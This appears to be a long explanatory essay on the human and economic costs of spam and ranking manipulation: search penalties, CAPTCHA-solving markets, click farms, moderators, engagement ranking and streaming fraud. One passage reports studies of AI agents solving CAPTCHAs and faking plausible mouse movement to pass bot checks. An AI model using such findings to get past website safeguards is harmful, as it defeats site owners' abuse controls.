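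Even then the reviewers would have to agree on what counts as an error. Blocking a genuine invoice is clearly an error, but a good website can drop from second place to twelfth simply because ten better ones overtook it. A loss of 90 percent or more across a whole site is harder to explain this way, particularly if the pages that replaced it are no better.

Google's own remarks are the best evidence that it made mistakes. In October 2024 it hosted a meeting for creators whose sites had lost traffic. Attendees reported that Google told many of them there was "nothing wrong" with their content. According to PPC Land, engineers looked at particular searches and could not work out why some good sites had suffered. Pandu Nayak, Google's chief scientist for search, told the group, "I have to say I am very very sorry for you", but said it would be irresponsible to promise recovery because he couldn't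 tell what would happen.

The public learned of these statements from the attendees, who had a stake in them, and the statements concern only the sites at the meeting. But admitting the errors did not help Google's reputation, which makes the accounts easier to believe. The accounts also show that an appeal could have achieved little. No employee had decided to demote these sites, so there was no decision to reverse, and the engineers could not simply have told the owners what to fix.

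### Renting out part of a trusted site

Google's policy on site reputation abuse, the renting out of a trusted site's standing, differs in that people make the decisions and the sites receive notice. *Explaining site reputation abuse* (Rijo, 2026) cites one estimate that a placement costs from $600 to more than $2,000, depending on the host. The arrangement is profitable because Google's systems generally treat a page as being as good as the rest of its domain, so the site-wide judgment that pushed small publishers down the rankings moves these pages up.

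A reviewer looks at the section's quality, its stated authors, its consistency with the rest of the site, and whether near-identical pages appear elsewhere. If the reviewer finds a breach, Google imposes a manual action, which penalises the section. The owner receives a notice and can ask Google to reconsider. The owner of a site demoted by SpamBrain, Google's automated system, gets no notice. Google held back from automating the new policy because it wanted to be exceedingly careful, according to its search liaison, Danny Sullivan.

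In May 2024 Google began enforcing its rule against using a publisher's reputation to rank outside content. Within a day or so, the coupon sections of CNN, USA Today, Fortune and the Los Angeles Times had stopped ranking. Forbes had already removed its coupon directory. At first a publisher could defend such content by showing that its own staff closely supervised it, but Google dropped that defence in November 2024.

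Getting a penalty lifted is also difficult. According to Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), hiding the pages from search engines doesn't lift it automatically. The owner must still reply to Google and explain the change. Moving the pages elsewhere on the same domain doesn't help either, and Google may treat it as an attempt to evade the policy and take broader action against the site.

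Publishers objected that the penalties caught ordinary business. *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises their case that sponsored sections, affiliate reviews and commercial partnerships are normal sources of income for a news organisation, and that a penalty could remove a publisher from search almost overnight. Google's policy does exempt wire stories, syndicated news, opinion columns and properly labelled affiliate links. The dispute is mostly about other commercial sections, which a publisher may run with a partner both to serve readers and to profit from its name.

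Small reviewers had reason to welcome the policy. Navarro said that, as far as she had seen, it had "levelled the playing field" in product reviews. She competes with the publishers it penalised, but her view makes sense because every rented review that Google removes leaves room for another site. Relaxing the policy to spare honest newspapers could push honest small sites back down the rankings.

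### The European Commission steps in

The German media company ActMeraki complained about Google's anti-spam policy in April 2025, and other European publishers raised similar concerns. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* records that the European Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Markets Act on 13 November. The Act requires Google to treat publishers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy* (2025) quotes the Commission's concern that the policy affected "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites". The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

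Google called the investigation "misguided" and "without merit", according to The Current. Nayak described the deals as "a pay-to-play scheme designed to fool our ranking systems and users". But in May 2026 Google offered the Commission changes to its spam policy, according to a Commission document cited in Reuters' *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026). Its discussions with the Commission led to the change to European penalties that August.

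In Europe, Google may still come to treat a rented section of a website as separate from its host over time. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, describes this as withdrawing a subsidy rather than pushing a page down, as a manual action does. The two may have much the same result for a worthless casino page on a university site.

If Google wrongly acts against a good section of a website, separating it from its host could do much less harm than penalising it, because separation removes only the benefit of the host's reputation. Suppose a page's score is its own merit plus a bonus for its host's reputation, and a page needs 50 points to reach the first page of results. A casino page with a merit of 10 and a newspaper's well-made buying guide with a merit of 52 each get a bonus of 45, so both appear on the first page. If Google separates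 them from their hosts, the casino page falls to 10 and drops off the first page, while the guide stays there with 52. If Google instead takes 60 points off each, the guide falls to 37 and drops off too.

Separation still does some harm, because a newspaper that checks its partner's work gives readers a reason to trust the section, and separating the section from the newspaper discards that information. Google has not said how long separation takes or, as Rijo points out, what a site owner would see while it happens. A publisher whose guide slips slowly down the results may find this harder to contest than a formal penalty. Owners of penalised sections can still ask Google to reconsider, and eligible owners can now take a dispute to mediation afterwards.

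In Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, welcomed "the repeal of this policy" and said the policy had unfairly penalised publishers. Google maintains that it protects searchers and still enforces it against results shown elsewhere. The Commission had aimed to finish its investigation by November 2026, but by early December there were no reports of a fine or of a formal end to the case. Regnier had said in August that the Commission would monitor how Google applies the new arrangement.

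## The human work both sides use up

Filters and rankings mostly burden people who send or publish things, but a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, burdens anyone who wants to open an account, buy a ticket or post a comment. Websites use CAPTCHAs because spammers need accounts, and a program that can register one free email account can register a hundred thousand. Each puzzle takes a few seconds of a visitor's unpaid time. Spammers also hire people to solve puzzles and click on posts, and platforms hire people to rate search results and take down harmful material.

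### Puzzles that programs learned to solve

The first CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters for visitors to type. In 2007 Luis von Ahn, one of their inventors, and his colleagues launched reCAPTCHA, which paired a known word with one that scanning software had failed to read, so people who proved they were human also helped transcribe old texts. Google bought the service in 2009.

By 2014 programs could read distorted text with more than 99 percent accuracy, according to *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023). That year Google introduced a second version of reCAPTCHA. Visitors tick a box marked "I'm not a robot" while Google's software examines their cookies and behaviour, and those who look suspicious have to sort photographs. By 2016 researchers had automated both steps.

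Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues argued in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010) that the economics of CAPTCHAs favoured websites over spammers. Spammers write new emails that filters have to recognise, but with CAPTCHAs the website makes new puzzles and the attacker has to recognise them. Suppose a program costs $10,000 to write and solves 30 percent of puzzles. Hired workers would charge $10,000 for 20 million correct answers, at 50 cents per thousand, so the program has to attempt more than 65 million puzzles before it costs less than hiring workers. The website can change its puzzle long before then. The owner of one solving service told the researchers that he had tried automation and found it "a big waste of time".

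### A dollar per thousand

He and his competitors hired people instead. When a spammer's software got a puzzle while registering a Gmail account, it sent the image to a service such as DeCaptcher, which charged $2 per thousand. DeCaptcher passed the image to PixProfit, a site where a worker typed the answer for a tenth of a cent, and the answer went back to Gmail. Motoyama and colleagues tested eight services for up to four months each. The median answer took 14 seconds, and most of the services got 86 to 89 percent of answers right.

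Advertised pay for solvers fell from as much as $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to $1.50 in mid-2008 and $1 in mid-2009. By 2010 the usual rate was 75 cents, and some workers earned 50 cents. Anyone with an internet connection could do the job, so recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Customers paid between $1 and $20 per thousand, depending on the service.

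A worker who takes 12 seconds per puzzle solves 300 an hour, which would have earned $3 at the 2007 rate and 30 cents at the 2009 rate. PixProfit paid nothing until a worker had earned $3, which would take about ten hours at that speed and the 2009 rate.

To find out where the workers lived, the researchers sent the services puzzles with numbers spelled out in 21 languages, including Klingon as a control. On average, workers did nearly as well in Chinese as in English. The researchers also sent puzzles with the instruction "Enter the current time" in one of 14 languages, and 78 percent of the usable answers matched the time zone that covers China.

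Kolotibablo, a Russian site that supplied workers to another service, published the earnings of its top 100 solvers. They averaged $106 a month at the start of December 2009 and $47 a month later, after the site cut its bonuses. At 75 cents per thousand, a solver had to complete about 63,000 puzzles to earn $47, which takes 210 hours at 12 seconds each. Some accounts may have had several people behind them, since the site advised workers that real money came from assembling an army of workers, according to Krebs on Security (2012). Motoyama and colleagues found the earnings roughly in line with those of low-paid textile workers in Asia, so the job may have been no worse than the alternatives. All of this work existed because someone wanted to get past a defence. Besides spammers, the customers included criminals who try out stolen passwords, according to F5, a security company whose investigator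 took a job as a solver.

At the American minimum wage, the ten seconds an honest person spent solving the puzzle were worth about 2 cents. A spammer could buy the answer for between a tenth and a fifth of a cent, so the honest person gave up time worth 10 to 20 times what the spammer paid.

Even so, the puzzles could stop abuse that earned very little. At $1 per thousand puzzles, requiring one for every email would cost a spammer $1,000 per million messages, while spam earned about $6 per million by estimates at the time. But websites put the puzzle at registration, and if each account sends a thousand messages before the provider closes it, the cost drops to $1 per million.

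### Adding up the seconds

For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues had 1,400 online workers solve 14,000 puzzles of the kinds that popular websites used, then compared the results with those of the best published attacks.

| Puzzle | People's time (seconds) | People's accuracy | Programs' time (seconds) | Programs' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
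| reCAPTCHA tick box | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA photographs | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha photographs | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Sliding a piece into place | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |

Programs were more accurate than people wherever the two could be compared. Some groups of people were faster, but only on reCAPTCHA's photographs. The comparison is indirect, because the programs' figures come from other laboratories' papers, some written years earlier and based on older puzzles. For distorted text, people's "accuracy" is only how often participants given the same image agreed on the answer.

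Older people took longer to solve CAPTCHAs, by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would take about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old. In a follow-up study, 174 of the 574 participants quit before finishing, although they were being paid. Those who had to solve CAPTCHAs while creating accounts were more than twice as likely to quit as those who had signed up to solve them. The overall quit rate of 30 percent is a poor guide to how many customers a shop would lose, because leaving a dull paid task isn't the same as abandoning a purchase.

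The most widely quoted total is 819 million hours, from *Dazed & Confused*. Its authors added reCAPTCHA to a real page at the University of California, Irvine, where students created accounts and recovered passwords. Over 13 months more than 3,600 people, who did not know about the study, took an average of 1.85 seconds to tick the box and 10.4 seconds when they also had to sort photographs. The average across all sessions was 3.53 seconds. The researchers then scaled up:

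2009–2014: 100 million a day × 5 years × 9.8 seconds = 497 million hours

2014–2023: 100 million a day × 9 years × 3.53 seconds = 322 million hours

One paper estimated that people had spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA and valued that time at $6.1 billion, using a minimum wage of $7.50 an hour. The paper's introduction attributes all of those hours to the second version of reCAPTCHA, but the calculation shows that most of them belong to the first.

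The 100 million figure comes from a 2010 Google page about reCAPTCHA, and the researchers assumed that it never changed. They consider it cautious, since use has probably grown. The students they timed were also young, practised and mostly on the campus network, and the online workers in the other study took about twice as long. Google's lawyers refused a request for its data, so outsiders can't make a much better estimate. The researchers' estimate averages about 58 million hours a year over 14 years, roughly a ninth of the 2012 estimate of time spent deleting spam.

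The paper's estimate that reCAPTCHA created $888 billion worth of tracking cookies is much weaker. It multiplies 329 billion sessions by $2.70, the average lifetime value of one cookie. A returning visitor usually carries the same cookie, so the total counts the same people many times.

The researchers conclude that the second version is a way to collect cookies and labelled photographs, disguised as security. They note that others had beaten image puzzles in 2010, four years before Google made them its fallback. This is good evidence that the security was weak, but not of Google's motive, because even a weak test blocks the crudest programs. Spammers were the reason for having a test, but Google chose to make visitors label photographs, whatever its intent.

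### People the tests shut out

Some people can't solve these puzzles at all. *Broken Access* (Akanda, Mahdad and Saxena, 2025) cites figures of 43 million blind people worldwide and another 295 million with moderate to severe visual impairment. Many use a screen reader, software that speaks the contents of a page aloud. It can't read distorted letters or describe a photograph puzzle, and if a website described the picture in text, programs could read the answer too.

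The accessibility organisation WebAIM surveyed 1,539 screen reader users in December 2023 and January 2024. Respondents named CAPTCHAs as the most problematic thing on the web, ahead of ambiguous links and images without descriptions (*WebAIM's 10th screen reader user survey*, 2024). CAPTCHAs have been at or near the top for more than a decade, according to Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025).

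The usual alternative is a recording of spoken characters over background noise. As the listener types one character, the screen reader says it aloud and drowns out the next. A11y Paradise's *Evaluating Existing Audio CAPTCHAs and an Interface Optimized for Non-Visual Use* summarises an experiment in which blind participants solved 42.9 percent of audio puzzles on the first try. A better interface raised this to 68.5 percent with the same recordings, so part of the burden came from careless design and did nothing for security. The same study reported that none of 15 blind high school students in a programming class could solve the audio puzzle that the course required.

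Programs have had less trouble with audio puzzles than blind people have. In 2017 researchers used Google's own speech recognition to build a program that passed 85 percent of reCAPTCHA's audio puzzles, taking about five seconds each. The two experiments used different puzzles, but a test does the opposite of what it is meant to do if most blind people fail it at first and most attacks pass.

### What AI agents have done to the tests

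*Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025) found that AI agents, models that operate a web browser by themselves, did far worse than people on interactive puzzles. A year later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90 percent of them, and four of the models read distorted text perfectly.

The researchers then accepted an answer only if the agent had also clicked and dragged in a plausible way. On the eight kinds of puzzle that allowed this check, Opus 4.6's score fell from 88 percent to 24 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 45 percent. A website can still catch many agents by watching how they solve a puzzle. But plausible movement is another proxy that programs can learn to imitate. By 2019, a trained program could get high scores from reCAPTCHA's behaviour check 97 percent of the time.

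Stronger models have come out since. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, cites reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had finished all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game made of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs. One of his readers, who had worked in biology for years, was stuck on level four, which involves picking out vegetables. Schneier also describes an Anthropic security report in which one of the company's most powerful models went over the same images until the puzzle expired. These uneven results do little to protect websites, since an attacker can use whichever model works.

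### Checking the device instead

Websites have responded by relying less on puzzles and more on what they can learn about the visitor, which makes browsing harder for people who hide that information. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, says that people who browse in a private window, or through a VPN that conceals their location, run into registration walls, blocked pages and repeated CAPTCHAs. These systems can't distinguish a person who is careful about privacy from a bot because neither has a history.

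Google now offers websites a challenge that asks visitors to scan a QR code with a phone. Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* (2026) call it "AI-resistant". It works on recent iPhones and on Android phones that run Google Play Services, the company's background software. Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) points out that phones whose owners have removed Google's software, often for privacy, fail by default. Scanning is also awkward for people who can't see where the code is.

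For now the challenge is a preview, and Google lets people who can't complete it choose a visual or audio puzzle instead. Programs can choose the puzzle too, so the phone check will stop few capable agents as long as Google offers that option. Removing it would shut out people without an approved phone.

Another approach is proof of personhood, which shows that a human is behind a request without identifying them. In June 2026 Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, announced that it was developing Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. According to TechSpot, a site that has good reason to believe a visitor is a person gives their browser anonymous tokens. The browser can later give one to another site as evidence that the request comes from a human, or an agent acting for one, without revealing the person's name or browsing history.

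If the design works, people with tokens would avoid both the puzzles and the tracking. But someone first has to vouch for them, and the sites best placed to do so are probably those where they have long-standing accounts, so people who avoid such accounts may still face the puzzles. Tokens could also be sold, as CAPTCHA answers were, unless issuers limit how many each person gets. To enforce a limit, an issuer has to keep track of who has received tokens.

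### Working for likes

A device check can confirm that an approved phone is present, but not that someone is using it honestly. In 2017 Thai police raided a house near the Cambodian border where three men were running a click farm, a business that sells likes, follows and views. Police found 474 iPhones and nearly 350,000 SIM cards, which the men were using to run accounts on the Chinese app WeChat.

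Other click farms use more people and fewer phones. A 2013 investigation for the British broadcaster Channel 4 found workers in Dhaka, Bangladesh, earning a dollar per thousand likes or follows, the same rate CAPTCHA solvers received in 2009. Customers paid about $15 per thousand, so the workers got roughly a fifteenth of the price, compared with half at DeCaptcher and PixProfit. Some worked through the night in rooms with barred windows. Reporters have documented the poor pay and conditions, but there is little clinical research on the workers' mental health.

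Nearly all of this work exists because of optimizers. Likes are worth buying only because feeds and shoppers treat them as a sign of popularity. If that stopped, the jobs would disappear, but this would not necessarily help the workers, who took the jobs because they had nothing better.

### Rating search results

Google has about 16,000 outside raters, who judge sample results so that its engineers can tell whether a change to the ranking improves them. In the United States, raters at RaterLabs, one of its contractors, earned about $10 an hour until early 2023, when a campaign by workers won them about $14. Many were limited to part-time hours. There is less evidence of psychological harm to raters than to moderators, but since 2017 Google has told raters to flag upsetting or offensive pages, so some have to read racist propaganda.

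Google's instructions to raters separate two judgments, which gives a rough way to tell the work caused by gaming from the work search would need anyway. Raters score how well a result meets the searcher's need, which they would have to do even if nobody cheated. American government researchers have paid people to make similar judgments since the early 1990s, for experiments on fixed collections of documents that nobody was trying to game. Raters also score the quality of the page itself, checking who wrote it, whether the site has a good reputation and whether the content is deceptive. Much of this checking is needed because of optimizers, though honest pages can be careless or wrong too. Google doesn't publish how raters split their hours between the two judgments.

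### Moderating what people post

The best-documented harm is to content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules. In 2019 the technology site The Verge reported that moderators reviewing Facebook posts for a contractor in Phoenix, Arizona, earned $15 an hour and watched videos of murders and animal cruelty, and that some had developed symptoms of trauma. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit on behalf of about 11,250 current and former American moderators. That averages about $4,600 each before legal fees, with larger payments for people who had a diagnosis.

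Moderators in Kenya earned much less, in some cases around $1.50 an hour. A psychiatrist assessed 144 of them for a lawsuit against Facebook's parent company, Meta, and found severe post-traumatic stress disorder in 81 percent, more than a hundred people. They had joined the lawsuit and volunteered for the assessment, so the percentage can't be applied to moderators in general.

Spammers cause very little of this harm. Software catches nearly all spam, which makes up most of what Facebook removes. In a typical quarter of 2021, Facebook removed around a billion pieces of spam, against about 30 million pieces of violent or graphic content. The posts that need a human decision are more often threats, abuse, or videos of killings and suicides. Some accounts share shocking videos to collect views, but people also post such material out of anger, cruelty or despair, or to document a war, and they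 would do so on a feed that nobody gamed. Platforms have more influence over the harm than spammers do, because they set moderators' pay, the number of videos each must watch in a day and the counselling available afterwards.

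## How engagement farming changes what everyone sees and makes

A feed's ranking strongly influences what people post, before moderators review any of it. A video may reach millions of viewers if it ranks well and almost nobody if it ranks badly. Engagement farmers study which posts rank highly and make similar ones. Newspapers, political parties and musicians depend on the same feeds, so many of them make similar posts too, or lose their audience to those who do.

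### How a feed scores a post

When someone opens an app, its software predicts how likely that person is to like, share or reply to each available post, and how long they would watch it. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(share) + w₃ × P(reply) + w₄ × expected watch time + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

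Facebook chooses how much each kind of response counts when it ranks posts. Using internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that from 2018 a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30. Suppose 1,000 people see a holiday photo and another 1,000 see a post insulting the people of a rival city. If the photo gets 100 likes and the insult gets 10 significant comments, the photo scores 100 points and the insult scores 300.

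| Post | Likes (1 point) | Reactions (5 points) | Significant comments (30 points) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 100 | 20 | 3 | 290 |
| Insult | 20 | 40 | 30 | 1,120 |

The insult scores almost four times as much, although fewer people responded to it. The responses in this example are invented, but a real post also did well by drawing criticism. BuzzFeed, an online publisher, wrote a list of things that almost all white people are "guilty of saying". It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many criticizing BuzzFeed for writing it. If all the comments had counted as significant, they would have been worth as much as 480,000 likes.

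### Bait, copies and payouts

An engagement farmer wants as much engagement as possible for as little work as possible. Begging for comments is the simplest method. Outrage works because people who disagree with a post reply to say so. Copying a post that has already done well saves the farmer from guessing what will work, and AI tools can produce many variations on it that don't look like copies.

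One TikTok video used Sesame Street characters to teach preschool children to count cookies, but the numbers didn't match the cookies. *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, by the video-editing software company Kapwing, found that the video's comments were full of short, meaningless strings of letters, which made the video more visible. Other engagement farmers follow the news. *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops* (Wilkins, 2026) describes content mills that have produced thousands of patriotic Facebook videos of AI-generated soldiers during the American war against Iran.

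Engagement farmers used to need something to sell, such as advertising on their own websites, but platforms that share revenue with creators have removed that need. Koebler (2024), in *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, reported that Facebook itself was paying people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for bizarre AI spam. They learned how to make it from YouTube influencers and from guides sold on the messaging app Telegram.

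Payouts favour people who post in bulk. Suppose a feed pays 5 cents per thousand views, and a farmer makes 1,000 clips at 10 cents each. If one clip gets 10 million views and the rest get none, the farmer earns $500 after spending $100. A film-maker who spends $500 on a single careful video needs 10 million views to break even. Koebler told NPR (2025) that the aim of AI spam is "to basically win the algorithmic lottery", and cheap clips give a farmer more chances at a hit.

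Farming views can pay well. Kapwing looked at the 100 most popular YouTube channels in each country, 15,000 in all, and classed 278 as AI slop, its term for careless AI-made content meant to farm views or sway opinion. It estimated that together they earned $117 million a year, according to the Daily Dot. The top ten accounted for $33.6 million of that, The Decoder reports, and most producers of slop live in middle-income countries where YouTube can pay more than the typical wage. The earnings figures are outside estimates, since YouTube doesn't publish what each channel earns.

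Some of the people who make these videos don't see themselves as engagement farmers. NPR interviewed Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a 21-year-old computer science student in the Philippines who makes one or two AI clips a day, many of them about kittens, and finds it creative and fun. His channel has nearly 600,000 subscribers and nearly 500 million views, according to the story (Michigan Public, 2025). When people comment that his work is slop, he replies with a heart and thanks them for their engagement. If a feed counts comments, their complaints may cause it to show the video to more people.

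### A model of clickbait and quality

Most posts combine some real quality with some bait. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, modelled how creators choose the mixture. Each creator makes one post and decides how much quality, q, and how many gaming tricks, g, to put into it. A trick might be a sensational headline or an offensive remark. In their main example:

engagement = q + g

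reader's benefit = q − g/t + α

creator's cost = q + γg

Here t is the reader's tolerance for tricks, and α is the reader's benefit from a post that took no effort. The cost of a unit of tricks, γ, lies between 0 and 1, so raising engagement with tricks always costs less than raising it with quality. A creator gains 1 when the platform shows their post to a reader, but bears the cost of making the post whether or not it is shown. Readers leave if their benefit falls below zero, so the platform picks the most engaging post that they would still accept.

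Suppose there are two creators, tricks are free, and t and α both equal 1. A creator will add tricks until readers are about to leave, which happens when g = q + 1. Engagement is then 2q + 1, so the creator with the higher quality wins, because readers tolerate more tricks in better posts. Neither creator can stick to one level of quality, since the other could win by going slightly higher. In equilibrium, each picks a quality at random between 0 and 1, and the higher of the two averages two thirds. Readers get fairly good posts but gain nothing from them, because the tricks cancel out the quality.

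The table compares this with other ways of choosing posts. The second row, in which clickbait costs half as much as quality, comes from working through the same equations.

| What the platform ranks by | Average quality | Average clickbait | Engagement | Reader's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, with free clickbait | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Engagement, with clickbait at half the cost of quality | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
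| Nothing (random choice) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

When a platform chooses posts at random, creators make no effort. Immorlica and colleagues proved that readers are still better off than under engagement ranking if they are all alike and an effortless post is worth something to them. If such a post is worth nothing to them, they gain nothing under either system. In a version of the model based on watch time, with two types of reader who differ in their tolerance for tricks, engagement ranking was better for readers than random choice in some cases and worse in others.

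Making clickbait harder to produce can also lower quality, as the second row shows, because creators put effort into clickbait that they would otherwise have put into quality. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, so that creators don't have to work out how to game them. This suggestion calls for caution because, in the table, readers' benefit rises slightly when clickbait becomes harder to produce, from 0 to 0.08, even though quality falls.

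Even a platform that cares only about engagement may lose by ranking for it. If readers have many different levels of tolerance, each creator aims at one kind of reader, can win only a small share of the audience, and so invests little in quality. Immorlica and colleagues constructed a case in which ranking by quality produced more engagement than ranking by engagement. In practice, though, a platform can't rank this way because it can't observe quality directly.

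The model's most doubtful assumption is that readers can judge a post before they read it. Clickbait usually works because they can't, so real readers may end up worse off than if they had left. The model also assumes that each creator makes only one post and has no reputation to protect. A creator who wants subscribers to come back has more reason to limit tricks.

Immorlica and colleagues tested their prediction that quality and tricks go together on tweets that 1,730 Twitter users had rated. They measured tricks by how angry a tweet's author seemed and quality by the tweet's number of likes. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are a poor measure of quality here because they are a form of engagement, and an angry tweet can collect them without being any better.

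### Facebook rewards arguments

Facebook's 2018 formula change is the best-documented case of a feed altering what people make. In late 2017 its users were liking, commenting on and resharing posts less than before, according to internal documents that CNN's Rachel Metz described. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family, because research suggested that passively watching videos was bad for people. Under the new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), Facebook awarded the 1, 5 and 30 points described above and multiplied them by factors that depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

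Hagey and Horwitz report that tests that August showed the change had worked for the business. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends and relatives more meaningful and trustworthy. But in Facebook's repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

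Publishers lost readers in the first half of 2018. Compared with the previous six months, traffic fell by 13 percent at BuzzFeed, 12 percent at ABC News, 46 percent at Breitbart and 53 percent at Topix, a site with local community forums. That autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Divisive posts, junk science and disgusting pictures still spread well, while BuzzFeed's news videos and articles about animals struggled. Peretti had an obvious interest in getting his traffic back, but Facebook's own data scientists took up the complaint and concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices.

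Political parties changed what they posted as well. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80 percent negative, which the team attributed to the new formula. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks but "ultimately 'you use what works.'" The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

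These accounts come from party staff, who might prefer to blame Facebook for their own choices, and the 80 percent is one team's estimate. Political conflict was also rising for other reasons. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 percent in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, and nobody can tell how much of that Facebook caused. A company spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions in the United States were growing long before Facebook existed. Still, parties in several countries, including some that worried about the long-term effect on democracy, gave the same explanation for going negative.

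These parties and publishers were reacting to a rule that rewarded their rivals for being nastier, though none of them was spamming. Readers who never commented on anything political saw the nastier posts too.

### Ten tweets from each feed

Milli and colleagues measured how Twitter's ranking changed individual users' feeds. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed, which a purely chronological feed would have shown. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. The researchers compared the two feeds of the same person at the same moment, rather than assigning people to different feeds.

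| What participants rated | Difference in the engagement feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

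If the ratings followed bell curves, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the engagement feed seemed angrier than a random chronological one about 63 percent of the time. By the same measure, people wanted to see more tweets like the one from the engagement feed about 52 percent of the time, which is close to chance. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed's selection. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so they evidently stayed longer for tweets they didn't especially want.

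The participants were volunteers from an online work platform, and they were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. Their ratings capture reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may fade quickly. To check the judgments about the tweets themselves, Milli and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, the same questions and got broadly similar answers.

### What a new account sees

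To see what TikTok promotes to someone it knows nothing about, Kapwing opened a new account in May 2026 and classified the first 500 videos. It counted 294 of them, or 59 percent, as AI slop. In an earlier test on a new YouTube account, 104 of the first 500 short videos, or 21 percent, were AI-generated.

A single account is weak evidence, because one early recommendation can affect hundreds of later ones. The two tests also took place at different times, while AI video was spreading quickly. Kapwing counted any video with obviously AI-made pictures as slop, so its total includes some that viewers may have enjoyed.

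In Kapwing's larger sample of 10,742 videos from popular TikTok tags, AI video made up 57 percent of the videos under children's tags, 35 percent in science and education, and 34 percent in health, but less than 2 percent in fashion, music and fitness. People had made only 3 of the 100 videos under the tag #cartoonkids. Small children can't tell when the number on screen doesn't match the cookies shown, so they can't be relied on to scroll past a careless video.

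AI-generated posts are harder to classify as engagement farming. *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites an estimate by the AI-detection company Pangram that 41 percent of posts on LinkedIn showed signs of AI generation. Some of the people posting were probably trying to reach a larger audience, but others may have wanted help with their English. Either way, a reader who wants to know what a colleague thinks has more text to read and less reason to believe the colleague wrote it.

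### A shared pot of royalties

The cost to bystanders is unusually easy to calculate in music streaming, because many services pay musicians from a common pool. Suppose the pool is $1 million and listeners play 100 million songs, so each play earns 1 cent. If farmers add 25 million fake plays, the total rises to 125 million and each play earns 0.8 cents. Honest musicians lose $200,000, or 20 percent of their income, to the farmers. In general, the share of income that honest musicians lose equals the fake plays' share of all plays.

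The streaming service pays out $1 million in both cases, so it loses nothing directly. Listeners don't notice the fake plays because nobody has to hear them.

A farmer can upload tracks and use software to generate fake plays. On Spotify, a song earns a royalty once someone has played 30 seconds of it, according to MusicRadar's *This change is about strengthening trust across the platform*. A program running around the clock can play about 2,790 31-second tracks a day, against 480 three-minute songs. At 1 cent a play, the short tracks earn about $28 a day instead of $4.80. Spotify's spam filter targets tracks of just over 30 seconds, mass uploads, and duplicates with altered details, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*.

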